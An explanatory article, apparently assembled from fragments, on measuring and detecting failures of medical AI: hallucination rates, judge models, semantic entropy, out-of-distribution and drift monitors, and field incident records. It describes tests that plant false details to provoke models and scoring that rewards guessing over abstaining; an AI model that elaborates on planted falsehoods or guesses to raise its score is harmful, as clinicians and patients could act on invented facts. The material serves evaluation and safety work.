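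Faulty reasoning can produce a wrong answer that contains no invented facts. The trade outlet HLTH (2026) describes a patient with a dry cough who was taking enalapril, a blood-pressure drug that often causes one. Several models attributed the cough to enalapril, and some advised stopping the drug, although the cough had started before her first dose. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly inferred that the cough came first but didn't use this in its final answer.

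### Why published rates can't be compared

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Much of this range comes from differences in units and references, and much of the rest from differences in test difficulty. The checklist also notes that only one of the 30 studies in a recent review analysed the risks to patients.

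Some tests are designed to provoke hallucinations. *Multi model assurance analysis* describes 300 simulated patient cases, each with one made-up detail, such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist. The researchers tested how often six models would accept the detail and elaborate on it. eMarketer reports rates of 50% to 82%, depending on the model, which appear to come from this test. A warning that some information might be inaccurate reduced the average from 66% to 44%. Lu, Liu and colleagues found that even the best model had a hallucination rate of 29.1% on *MHB*, another deliberately hard test. A hospital can't use these figures to estimate how often a model will invent something when the records are accurate, but the first test does give reason for caution when records contain mistakes.

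Comparisons with human-written notes have the same problem. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of 1 error and 4 omissions per human-written note. Their revised prompt led to 84 omissions in 25 notes, or 3.4 per note, which looks slightly better. But different people graded the two sets of notes, and slightly stricter grading could reverse the order.

### General models against medical ones

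*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare (2025)* tested 11 models on the same seven tasks, which makes their results easier to compare. The tasks covered medical reasoning and finding biomedical information. The paper defines a hallucination broadly, as any output that is factually wrong, illogical or unsupported by authoritative evidence in a way that could change a clinical decision. This definition includes faulty reasoning as well as factual errors.

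Seven of the models were general-purpose and four were specialised for medicine. One might expect the specialists to do better, but the median share of responses without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The test statistic, a Mann–Whitney U of 27, makes the result easy to picture. Seven general models and four medical ones form 28 possible pairs, and the general model did better in 27 of them. A result this lopsided in either direction would occur by chance about 1.2% of the time. (The paper also gives an effect size of −0.64, which doesn't fit, because the usual formula turns 27 out of 28 into 0.93.)

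The paper concludes that safety comes from broad knowledge and reasoning ability rather than from narrow medical training. That may be right, but the comparison can't establish it. An earlier version of the paper lists medical models built on older, fairly small general models, so size and age could explain much of the gap. A fairer test would compare the same model before and after medical training.

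Asking models to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons, after a correction for the number of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to over 97%. Asgari and colleagues found that an extra step multiplied the errors, but their task was different. Exam-style questions often require deduction, and writing out the steps can help with that. Summaries require little deduction, and an intermediate list of facts is one more place to lose or distort something.

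Physicians then audited the remaining hallucinations and attributed 64–72% to failures in reasoning about causes or time, like the enalapril case, and the rest to gaps in knowledge. If that is typical, giving a model access to a medical library will not fix most of the remaining errors.

The results of such audits depend on who does them. In the earlier version, seven annotators with medical training graded answers about 20 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Their agreement was 0.272 on the type of hallucination and 0.347 on the risk, using a measure similar to the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two people share by the number of different labels they used between them. Three annotators objected to different things in one timeline written by GPT-4o. The first said it left out an important stomach operation, the second that it ignored when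 the patient had visited the doctor, and the third that it put findings at the wrong times. The first objection is about an omission, but the annotator had to record it as a kind of hallucination.

The paper also reports a survey of 70 clinicians, in which 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought they could harm patients. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of people out of 70, so some people evidently skipped questions. "Clinicians" is also a loose description, because the paper's earlier version lists 75 participants, of whom only 23 were physicians and 15 were data scientists or analysts. In that version, 59 people rated the impact of the hallucinations they had met. Nine chose "no impact", 22 "low", 21 "moderate" and seven a higher rating. The 50 people who reported any impact make up 84.7% of the 59. If the paper's figure for harm comes from this question,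 it includes the 22 people who rated the impact as low. The survey is decent evidence that people who use these models for medical work encounter hallucinations, but weak evidence about harm.

### Results for models from 2026

*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) tested GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five difficult cases written by clinicians. Each case had a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, weighted by importance. On average, Claude met 47% of the criteria, GPT 38% and Gemini 37%.

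The models met 80–90% of the lowest-weight criteria but only 32.4–41.7% of the critical ones, and all three failed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria. Five cases are too few to rank the models reliably, but the gap between lowest-weight and critical criteria is large enough to take seriously. The failure rate is not a hallucination rate, because a model can fail a criterion by leaving something out as well as by getting it wrong.

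### Checking claims against a source

Hospitals can't have two doctors grade every answer, so they need automatic detectors. The most direct kind compares the answer with the patient's notes or a medical reference. It splits the answer into claims, looks for the relevant passage in the source, and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or missing. The invented CT scan from the first section would have no support in the patient's notes, so a clinician would get a warning.

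The choice of source matters as much in a claim check as it does in a study. In the test with planted details, the non-existent laboratory test would pass a check against the patient's record because it appears there. A medical reference would be a better source in that case, but it can't confirm whether a given patient had a scan. An answer can also pass a claim check if its facts are all correct but its reasoning is bad.

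False alarms are a practical problem when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hallucinated sentences and wrongly flags 10% of the others. In 10,000 sentences with a hallucination rate of 1.47%, it finds 132 of the 147 hallucinations and raises 985 false alarms. Only 12% of its warnings are correct, so doctors may stop reading them.

### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Another kind of detector needs no source. When a model doesn't know something, its answers often change from one attempt to the next, as with the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Tauman Kalai. Semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, measures how much the answers differ in meaning:

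1. Ask the model the same question several times, with randomness switched on.
2. Have a language model compare the answers in pairs. Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other. "5 mg every 12 hours" and "5 mg twice a day" pass for most purposes. "10 mg a day in total" does not, because it could also mean one dose of 10 mg.
3. Put answers with the same meaning into one group.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups.
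5. Warn the user or withhold the answer if the entropy is above a limit, which developers choose by testing questions with known answers.

In the simplest version,

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of the answers in each group. Suppose a doctor asks for the dose of a drug, and ten attempts produce ten different sentences. Five of them mean 5 mg twice a day, three mean 10 mg twice a day and two mean 5 mg once a day. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 1.03. If all ten sentences mean the same dose, it is zero.

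The grouping is essential. Without it, ten different sentences always have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, whether or not the model keeps changing the dose:

| Ten differently worded answers | Entropy of the wording | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All give the right dose | 2.30 | 0 |
| Three different doses, split 5, 3 and 2 | 2.30 | 1.03 |
| All give the same wrong dose | 2.30 | 0 |

### When the same false answer keeps coming back

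Semantic entropy misses the errors in the last row of the table because it measures only whether a model's answers are consistent. A model that repeats the same false answer scores the same as one that repeats the truth. A model can repeat a false answer when its training text contains a common mistake or a strong association. According to HLTH, training data are full of examples that link a dry cough to drugs like enalapril. A model that has learned this link may name the drug as the cause in ten answers out of ten.

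Taking more samples doesn't help, because a hundred identical wrong answers also have an entropy of zero. Turning off the randomness makes the problem worse. Asgari and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a temperature of zero, which makes it choose the most likely word at each step. Repeated notes from the same transcript would therefore have been nearly identical, whether or not they were accurate.

A code defect can also produce consistent errors. The misplaced sliding window in vLLM affected every answer Gemma 3 gave through that engine, so the sandwich order could come out wrong in much the same way each time. High entropy doesn't identify the cause either, because a defect may corrupt the output differently on each attempt. Semantic entropy can help an engineer decide whether to trust an answer, but the engineer still needs a differential test to find out whether the engine caused the error.

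### A second model as judge

Developers often ask another language model to grade the answers, usually with a rubric. Farrow and colleagues show that this grading can miss dangerous errors. In one of their examples, the same judge model, using the same rubric, gave indistinguishable scores to an answer with a safe instruction and an answer with a dose a hundred times too high.

A more systematic experiment used 490 pairs of correct and hallucinated answers to medical questions. A score of 1 means the judge always rates the correct answer higher, and 0.5 is chance. On the hardest hallucinations, rubrics with detailed factual criteria scored only 0.792, even though the program that wrote them had access to information about the right answer. Without those criteria, the score fell to 0.662 and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Adding criteria for known types of error and looking up facts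 each improved detection, but both also flagged some of the original answers.

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared model judges with physicians on five sets of clinical tasks. For each task, the best commercial model performed as follows:

| Task | Best judge | Agreement with physicians | Physicians' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM Healer cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 77% |
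| Emergency-room cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 88% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 67% |
| NEJM case conferences | GPT-5 | 87% | 92% |
| Decisions about management | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 95% |

The apparent near draw in the table depends on picking the best judge after the results were known. On the landmark cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28–30% of the time. A hospital that chose Claude because it did well on the first two tasks would have had a poor judge for the third. The shortfall was largest in management decisions, where a wrong answer leads most directly to a wrong treatment.

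Model judges do better with narrow questions. In the experiment by Ismail and colleagues, three model judges matched the experts' verdicts on 92.8–94.6% of 552 individual criteria. This shows that the judges can apply a rubric, but not that they can catch errors the rubric's author didn't anticipate, and invented facts are often errors of this kind.

### Letting the model decline to answer

Detectors reduce harm only if someone acts on their warnings, and the simplest action is to withhold the answer. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a semantic-entropy limit withholds 25 answers, of which 14 are wrong and 11 right. The doctor then sees 75 answers with 6 errors, which lowers the error rate from 20% to 8% but also withholds 11 correct answers. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time to each of the 6 remaining questions, no stricter limit will remove those errors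 without withholding everything.

Whether developers build such a model depends partly on how they score it, as in the experiment with SimpleQA. Med-HALT, the benchmark in the earlier version of the 11-model study, does penalise mistakes, but too lightly to discourage guessing. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.25. With four options, a random guess earns an average of 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/4, or about 0.06 points, so a model that always guesses still outscores one that answers "I don't know" and earns nothing.

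### Is hallucination a separate kind of failure?

Some engineers think "hallucination" is the wrong word. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby write that "everything an LLM does is a 'hallucination'", because otherwise it would just be a search engine for its training data. A correct diagnosis and an invented CT scan come from the same process of generating likely text. Post-training suppresses many of the harmful outputs, but imperfectly, because there are huge numbers of rare ones. On this view, no separate part of the model produces the hallucinations.

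They are right that the same mechanism produces true and false answers. The bounds on hallucination in base models also support this, since the false birthdays in that proof come from the same training as the true ones. But a shared mechanism doesn't by itself rule out a separate category. A processor executes faulty and correct code in the same way, yet code defects still form a category because somebody can locate and correct the mistake. Treating hallucinations as a category requires some other basis.

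One good reason to treat hallucination as a separate failure mode is how people detect it and what harm it does. Someone can find a hallucination by comparing a single answer with a source, whereas bias usually shows only across many decisions and drift only over time. The harm is also distinctive, because a doctor who reads a false statement that a scan has confirmed a clot may not order the scan. A safety team can therefore plan tests and safeguards for hallucination without assuming that hallucination has its own mechanism.

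A team that sorts failures by symptom may stop looking for causes. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, point out that an AI agent stuck in a loop and one that gradually breaks a safety rule can both be labelled "planning failure", although they need different repairs. Similarly, "hallucination" can cover a missing fact that a search might supply, a model that blames the drug despite having both dates in its input, or a defect in the serving engine. The label should therefore record what went wrong in the answer, and a separate field should record the cause.

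Bloomfield and Rushby's own remedy also needs the category. They want independent checks outside the model, done by conventional software where possible and otherwise by a different, more reliable AI system. Someone has to specify what those checks should look for, and "everything the model produces" is too broad to use as a specification.

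## Experiments on detecting unfamiliar inputs and drift

A doctor can check an invented CT scan against the patient's notes as soon as the answer appears. When the skin classifier calls a burn a harmless mole, or the fraud model blocks an honest purchase, there is often nothing to check the answer against until much later. Engineers therefore monitor what goes into the model and what comes out of it. They may want to know any of three things:

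- whether a particular input is unlike the training data
- whether the whole stream of inputs has changed
- whether the model is now wrong more often

An unfamiliar input, a change in the overall stream of inputs, and a rise in the model's error rate can each occur without the others. For a model that reads chest X-rays in a hospital for adults, an X-ray of a child is unusual, but one child doesn't change the stream, and the model may read the image correctly. A new scanner that makes every image slightly brighter changes the stream, although no single image looks odd. If doctors adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia, the model is wrong more often even though the images stay the same.

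### Four scores for a single input

A detector of unfamiliar inputs gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a limit. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the model's confidence in its top answer:

score(x) = maxₖ p(k | x)

This check flags an input as suspicious when the model's confidence is low. It needs no extra computation, but it would miss the burn that the model classified as a "harmless mole" with 99.75% confidence, and the ReLU theorem gives a reason to expect more such cases.

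Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, the list of numbers h that it computes just before the class scores. An engineer calculates the average features μ_c of each class in the training data, and a matrix Σ that records how much the features normally vary, separately and together. Then

distance² = min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The matrix converts raw distances into something like standard deviations. Suppose one feature normally varies by about 1 and another, independently, by about 10. An input 5 units off in the first feature has a squared distance of 25, but one 5 units off in the second has a squared distance of only 0.25.

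To measure reconstruction error, engineers train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress each input x into a short code and rebuild it as r(x). The score is ‖x − r(x)‖², the total squared difference between the two. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) explains that this method assumes the autoencoder will rebuild new inputs of a familiar kind well and unfamiliar inputs badly. Neither assumption always holds. A shift of a single pixel can produce a large error even if the autoencoder rebuilds familiar images perfectly.

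An ensemble is a group of models, usually trained on the same data from different random starting points. If H is entropy, the measure of spread from the previous section, then

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

If two skin classifiers both give 50% to "harmless mole" and 50% to "melanoma", their average prediction has an entropy of 0.69. Each model's own prediction has the same entropy, so the disagreement, which is the difference between the two, is zero. Both predictions indicate that the image is ambiguous. If one model gives 99% to "harmless mole" and the other gives 99% to "melanoma", the average is again 50–50, but each model's own entropy is only 0.06. The disagreement is then 0.64, which suggests that the training data didn't determine how to classify the image.

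### How to measure a detector

Suppose a team tests a detector on 100 unfamiliar and 100 familiar images and sorts the scores into four bands:

| Score | Unfamiliar images | Familiar images |
|---|---|---|
| Very suspicious | 50 | 2 |
| Suspicious | 30 | 8 |
| Slightly suspicious | 15 | 20 |
| Normal | 5 | 70 |

The usual summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Here the AUROC is about 0.91.

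To catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar images, the team has to raise an alarm for everything in the top three bands. Those bands include 30 of the familiar images, so the false-alarm rate at 95% detection is 30%. For a safety check, this number is usually more informative than an average over all possible limits, because a deployed check uses a single limit.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures something else, the overconfidence of the model itself. A tester groups the answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers:

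ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 110 (55%) | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 (70%) | 10 points |
| 99% | 500 | 450 (90%) | 9 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 9, or 8.5 percentage points. A low ECE can hide the failure that matters most here. A model that gives every answer 90% confidence has an ECE of zero if it gets all 90 skin images right and all 10 burns wrong.

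### Why most alarms are false

Most warnings from the hallucination detector in the previous section were false because hallucinations were rare, and unfamiliar inputs cause the same problem. Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar and a detector catches 95% of them, with a false-alarm rate of only 5%. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 95 unfamiliar ones and 495 familiar ones, so only 16% of its alarms are right. In general,

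share of alarms that are right = d × u / (d × u + f × (1 − u))

where u is the share of unfamiliar inputs, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be right, this detector would need a false-alarm rate just below 1%.

The detector still does some good, since only 5 of the 9,410 inputs it accepts are unfamiliar. Whether that justifies 495 needless interruptions depends on the effects of an interruption. A second look by a nurse may take little time, but a car that brakes whenever its camera gets an odd picture is itself dangerous.

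### What the benchmarks found

Real detectors often do much worse than this. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, trained four networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and tested three detectors on images from elsewhere. With the maximum softmax probability, two of the networks gave these results:

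| Unfamiliar images | DenseNet-121: AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | VGG16: AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 200 categories | 0.87 | 57% | 0.85 | 60% |
| House numbers | 0.95 | 13% | 0.89 | 31% |
| Random noise | 0.99 | 3% | 0.33 | 98% |

If 1% of inputs were unfamiliar photographs, fewer than 2% of the alarms with DenseNet-121 would be correct. The last row shows results for random noise, which any person can tell apart from a photograph. With VGG16, the detector ranked noise as more familiar than real test photographs, and the two more elaborate detectors did even worse, with AUROCs of about 0.06. All three detected noise well with DenseNet-121, even though both networks had the same training data and settings.

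*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) suggests that this wasn't an isolated result. The particular pairing of model and detector explained over 20% of the variation in detection performance, and training methods that raised a model's accuracy sometimes made detection worse. So a team that retrains its model has to retest its detector, even if the detector hasn't changed.

### Do the detectors measure the wrong thing?

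Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores won't solve the problem. A user wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Softmax confidence measures how sure a classifier is about which of its known labels to assign, and Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the input's features are. An input from a different distribution can still get a confident label and have ordinary features.

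In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks to about 95% accuracy was then shown dogs. It had never needed to learn to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost completely, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

They also measured how much of the error any detector could avoid. They trained an "oracle", a simple classifier that receives a network's features along with the true labels, familiar or unfamiliar. If even the oracle can't separate two images, no detector that works from those features can. On a hard set of unfamiliar images, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect, even with features from the largest model they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data. Ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle because their designers can't know in advance which features will matter.

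Softmax confidence was a poor way to detect unfamiliar images. The networks had low confidence on photographs containing several objects, although such photographs are common in the training data, and high confidence on many unfamiliar images. Across 14 networks, confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

The usual remedies have problems of their own:

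- **More models.** Disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulate, because the data leave less room for models to differ. Li, Lu and colleagues tested this with a Bayesian classifier, which averages over many possible parameter settings much as an ensemble does, and detection got worse with more training data.
- **Training on outliers.** Developers can train a model to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images. This improved detection on most of the benchmarks, but it cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%.
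- **An "anything else" class.** A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice.
- **A model of the inputs themselves.** A generative model estimates how likely each input is under the training data, which seems to be just what a detector needs. But suppose familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values treats −2 and +2 as equally unlikely, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below zero does better, at 0.92, because it treats every higher value as more suspicious.

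The safety review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports that detectors trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs tend to outperform the others, but need complete and accurate labels with good coverage. That requirement is realistic in a factory with a dozen known defects, but not on a public road.

### Replies to the criticism

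*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, answers the criticism by name and mostly agrees with it. It starts from a detector that scored an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents. The supposedly unfamiliar documents were memos, but memos also appeared in the classifier's training data and in the examples that defined "familiar" for the detector. The detector correctly classed memos as familiar, and the benchmark counted this as a mistake. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the classifier, the same detector scored 0.911.

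The fault was in the test set's data, but the score alone made the method look hopeless. An AUROC below 0.5 is a reason to look for such a fault but doesn't prove one, because VGG16 scored far below 0.5 on noise that wasn't in its training data. Balachandran therefore also checks whether a classifier that is told which documents count as unfamiliar can separate them almost perfectly, as it can with a leaked class. On 52 test cases with known answers, the combined check found 18 of 20 leaks and raised one false alarm.

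The gap that Li, Lu and colleagues describe remained after the leak was repaired. In 19 clean settings, a classifier with access to the labels separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without the labels closed the gap. So some of the bad results in this field come from faulty benchmarks, but repairing the benchmarks doesn't remove the limitation.

Researchers disagree more about generative models. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested many detectors on recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG). Accuracy dropped substantially on unfamiliar recordings, and only the generative methods protected against the resulting failures. The bell-curve example shows that generative detectors aren't guaranteed to work, but they can still work well on EEG. A hospital would have to test a detector on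 its own kind of data.

A safety engineer may also object to the goal of detecting unfamiliar inputs. An unfamiliar input matters mainly because the model might get it wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays come from another hospital, and the model misreads 15 of them and 45 of the other 900. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would withhold all 100, preventing only 15 of the 60 errors and discarding 85 correct answers.

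Experiments confirm that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task from detecting a model's errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to find unfamiliar inputs did worse at finding the model's errors. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the same network, each trained differently. One was better at rejecting handwritten digits as unfamiliar, while the other was better at giving low confidence to its own mistakes.

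Their solution uses two scores, each with its own limit, and accepts an answer only if the input looks familiar enough and the model is confident enough. They count an acceptance as correct only when the input is familiar and the answer is right. Two scores did clearly better than one when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data. The second score added little when the images were similar to the training data, and people are also most likely to overlook these inputs.

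Li, Lu and colleagues have the stronger argument about guarantees, which is that a good benchmark score doesn't establish that a detector will catch the next kind of unfamiliar input. A detector that reliably rejects a photograph of a foot sent to a chest X-ray model is still worth having, provided the assurance case claims no more for it than that.

### How to test a stream

Many changes are invisible in single inputs. To find them, engineers compare a batch of recent inputs with a reference batch from a period when the model worked well. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one number at a time, such as the patient's age or the model's confidence:

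D = max over t of |share of reference values ≤ t − share of recent values ≤ t|

If 30% of the reference patients were 50 or younger and 45% of recent ones are, D is at least 0.15.

For images, engineers usually turn each one into a list of numbers first and then apply a test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In its common approximate form, a function φ expands each list into many further numbers, so that differences in shape and spread also show up in the averages:

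MMD² ≈ ‖average φ(reference) − average φ(recent)‖²

To find out whether the result could be chance, they mix the two batches together and divide them at random 999 times, recalculating the value each time. If b of these divisions give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000.

The same tests work on the model's outputs. If a model used to report pneumonia in 8% of images and now reports it in 15%, something has changed, and this can be detected without knowing the correct diagnoses. An output monitor is not triggered by changes that don't affect the model's answers, which can be an advantage.

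These tests also have a base-rate problem. A team that runs one daily and raises an alarm whenever p is below 0.05 can expect about 18 false alarms a year from a stream that never changes.

Measuring directly whether a model is wrong more often requires true outcomes. These may arrive weeks later, or only if a hospital pays a radiologist to label images. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) calls this kind of monitoring attractive but often infeasible for that reason. Small samples are also noisy. If accuracy is really 90%, the accuracy measured on 100 cases typically varies by about 3 percentage points, so a drop to 85% could easily be luck. With 1,000 cases the variation is about 1 point, and the same drop would be very unlikely to be luck.

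Some algorithms try to estimate a model's accuracy without true outcomes, for example from the model's confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten of them on 1,444 trained models and 29 data sets. The algorithms worked for some kinds of change, such as artificial image corruption, but not reliably for the complex changes that occur in practice.

### Changing who the patients are

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative experiments on changes in the mix of patients. The experiments used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario, and a model for detecting 14 findings. They compared three monitors that used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD): one based on the images, one on the model's outputs, and one on both.

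The arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020 was a real change, obvious to any radiologist. The combined monitor detected the start and end of the first wave, with some delay. The model's AUROC, which here measures how well it ranks patients with a finding above patients without it, hardly changed.

Kore and colleagues also simulated changes by replacing part of a batch with extra patients of one type, in steps from 5% to 50%. With 4,000 images in each batch, the combined monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected increases in patients over 65, or in inpatients, only when they reached 30%. They couldn't explain the difference. They first thought increases in rare groups might be easier to detect, but inpatients were the largest group and were still easier to detect than outpatients.

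Detection depended heavily on batch size. The monitor detected a 40% increase in male patients with 4,000 images, but no increase of any size with 500. A large hospital may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months, and by then the affected patients have gone home.

Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that performance is a poor indicator of drift. Drift that leaves performance unchanged may pose little danger, but a steady average AUROC doesn't show that performance is unchanged. An average over 14 findings can hide a drop in one of them, and in these experiments the scores for single findings moved more than the averages did. AUROC also depends only on ranking, so it can stay the same when a disease becomes rarer and most alarms become false.

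The other weakness is in how hospitals collect the true outcomes. Suppose a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month to match its patient mix, and the model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women. The measured accuracy is 90.8%. If women later make up 90% of patients, the real accuracy falls to 81.2%, but the monthly check still gives 90.8% until somebody changes the sample. A drift monitor would detect the shift in patients and alert the hospital to update the sample.

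### Changing the images

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested changes to the images rather than to the mix of patients. They altered brightness, contrast, blur, noise, rotation and other properties in 30 ways and ran two chest X-ray models on the results. A monitor of the models' internal features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a monitor of their outputs did so in 52%. Each test compared only 200 images with 200 others. Such small batches were enough here, probably because the changes affected every image, whereas a shift in the mix of patients leaves most images as they were. On unaltered images, each monitor raised one or two false alarms in 30 tests.

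Badea and colleagues also tested the monitors on changes to the features that did not affect the outputs. The last step of these models calculates the outputs as z = Wh + b, where h holds 1,024 features. If an output were h₁ + h₂, for example, adding 5 to h₁ and subtracting 5 from h₂ would change the features but not the output. They found changes of this kind that left all 18 outputs the same to 13 decimal places. The feature monitor raised an alarm in all six tests, and the output monitor raised none. The feature monitor was working correctly, because the features had changed, but no patient would have received a different result.

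They also did the reverse and moved the outputs by fixed amounts. With two further models, the feature monitor missed all six of these changes. The output monitor caught the four larger ones, which made the models' probabilities less accurate. With the original two models, the feature monitor caught five of six, so neither monitor can replace the other.

The shift in average output was the best predictor of how much worse the probabilities would get. The feature monitor did no better on this than guessing the average damage from other kinds of alteration, but it was the best predictor of lost ranking ability. Calibration error fell in 22 of the 60 combinations of model and alteration, so a change could also help. The two original models were mediocre and missed the researchers' own quality threshold, but the main result also held for two further models that were somewhat better.

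Other experiments are consistent with these findings. *CheXstray* (Soin, 2022) simulated drift in chest X-rays and found that a drift measure that doesn't use true outcomes broadly agreed with measured performance. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) followed 18 months of real X-rays across the start of the pandemic. The monitor detected the change, but performance on lung opacity improved afterwards, while performance on another category rose and then dipped.

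*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* tested a model that checks whether a feeding tube is in the right place. Sudden changes of X-ray manufacturer, patient age and hospital department all reduced the model's performance. The drift test clearly detected the first two (p < 0.001). The department change, a switch to images from the emergency department, gave p = 0.05, so a slightly stricter threshold would have missed it.

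### Crash logs, regression tests and software updates

A crash log can't replace any of these monitors, because the software doesn't crash when it encounters a burn or a younger set of patients. It computes an answer as usual and records the request as successful.

Regression tests on old data miss drift for a different reason. If a hospital runs its model every night on the same 1,000 X-rays from 2023, an unchanged model will give the same answers every night, however much the patients have changed since. The test usefully confirms that the software still does what it did in 2023, but it doesn't measure how well the model works on this year's patients.

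Drift monitors do react to software changes. If an update to the image preparation software rounds dimensions differently and shifts each image by a pixel, reconstruction errors may jump, although a radiologist would see no difference. A new scanner setting or image library can also cause many of the alterations that Badea and colleagues tested, such as changes in brightness and resolution, in every image at once. Retraining the model can also trigger a feature monitor because the reference features came from the old model, so engineers have to recompute the reference after each retraining.

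An engineer therefore can't tell from an alarm whether patients or programs have changed, and Kore and colleagues note that there is not yet a trustworthy automatic method for finding the cause. The engineer can investigate by running raw X-ray files from before the alarm through both the old and the new software. If only the new software sets off the monitor, the update caused the alarm, and the engineer can look for the line of code that moved the pixel. If neither version does, the recent images differ, and the next step is to compare patients, scanners and departments. However, the raw files have to come from early enough in the processing chain. If the scanner's own software changed, files saved before that change will pass through both versions without an alarm, and the defect will look like a change in the patients.

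## Records from deployed systems

Field records are the data that a system and its users produce in ordinary operation, such as the data a hospital examines when it investigates a drift alarm. They can show how often a deployed system fails, which no proof or laboratory test can. They also reveal causes of failure that an experimenter might not think to test, such as a program drafting its summaries overnight, before the morning's blood results are available.

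Records from deployed systems have fairly basic weaknesses. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how often people used the system. They omit failures that people didn't notice or didn't report. Whoever files a report has usually seen a wrong output but has no access to the code, training data or parameters, so the cause they give may be a guess.

### Counts with and without a denominator

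California requires companies that test automated cars to report disengagements, in which the system gives up control or the human driver takes it back. Companies also report their mileage, so anyone can calculate a rate. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) gives Waymo's rate for 2017 as 0.178 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or about one every 5,600 miles. This isn't a failure rate, because a nervous driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, and a company that tests on quiet suburban roads will have a lower rate than one that tests in a city centre.

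In November 2026, the French medicines agency, ANSM, warned the public in *Médicaments et traitements* that an AI's advice on medicines can be dangerous. Clubic's *L’ANSM alerte sur les conseils de l’IA pour doser les médicaments* reports that eight people in France had adverse effects after following such advice between 2024 and 2026, and one of them went to hospital. They were 17 to 89 years old, and half were 18 or younger. Two had taken too much paracetamol, which can permanently damage the liver, and a pregnant woman had taken too much of a migraine medicine. ANSM had no denominator with which to turn this count into a rate.

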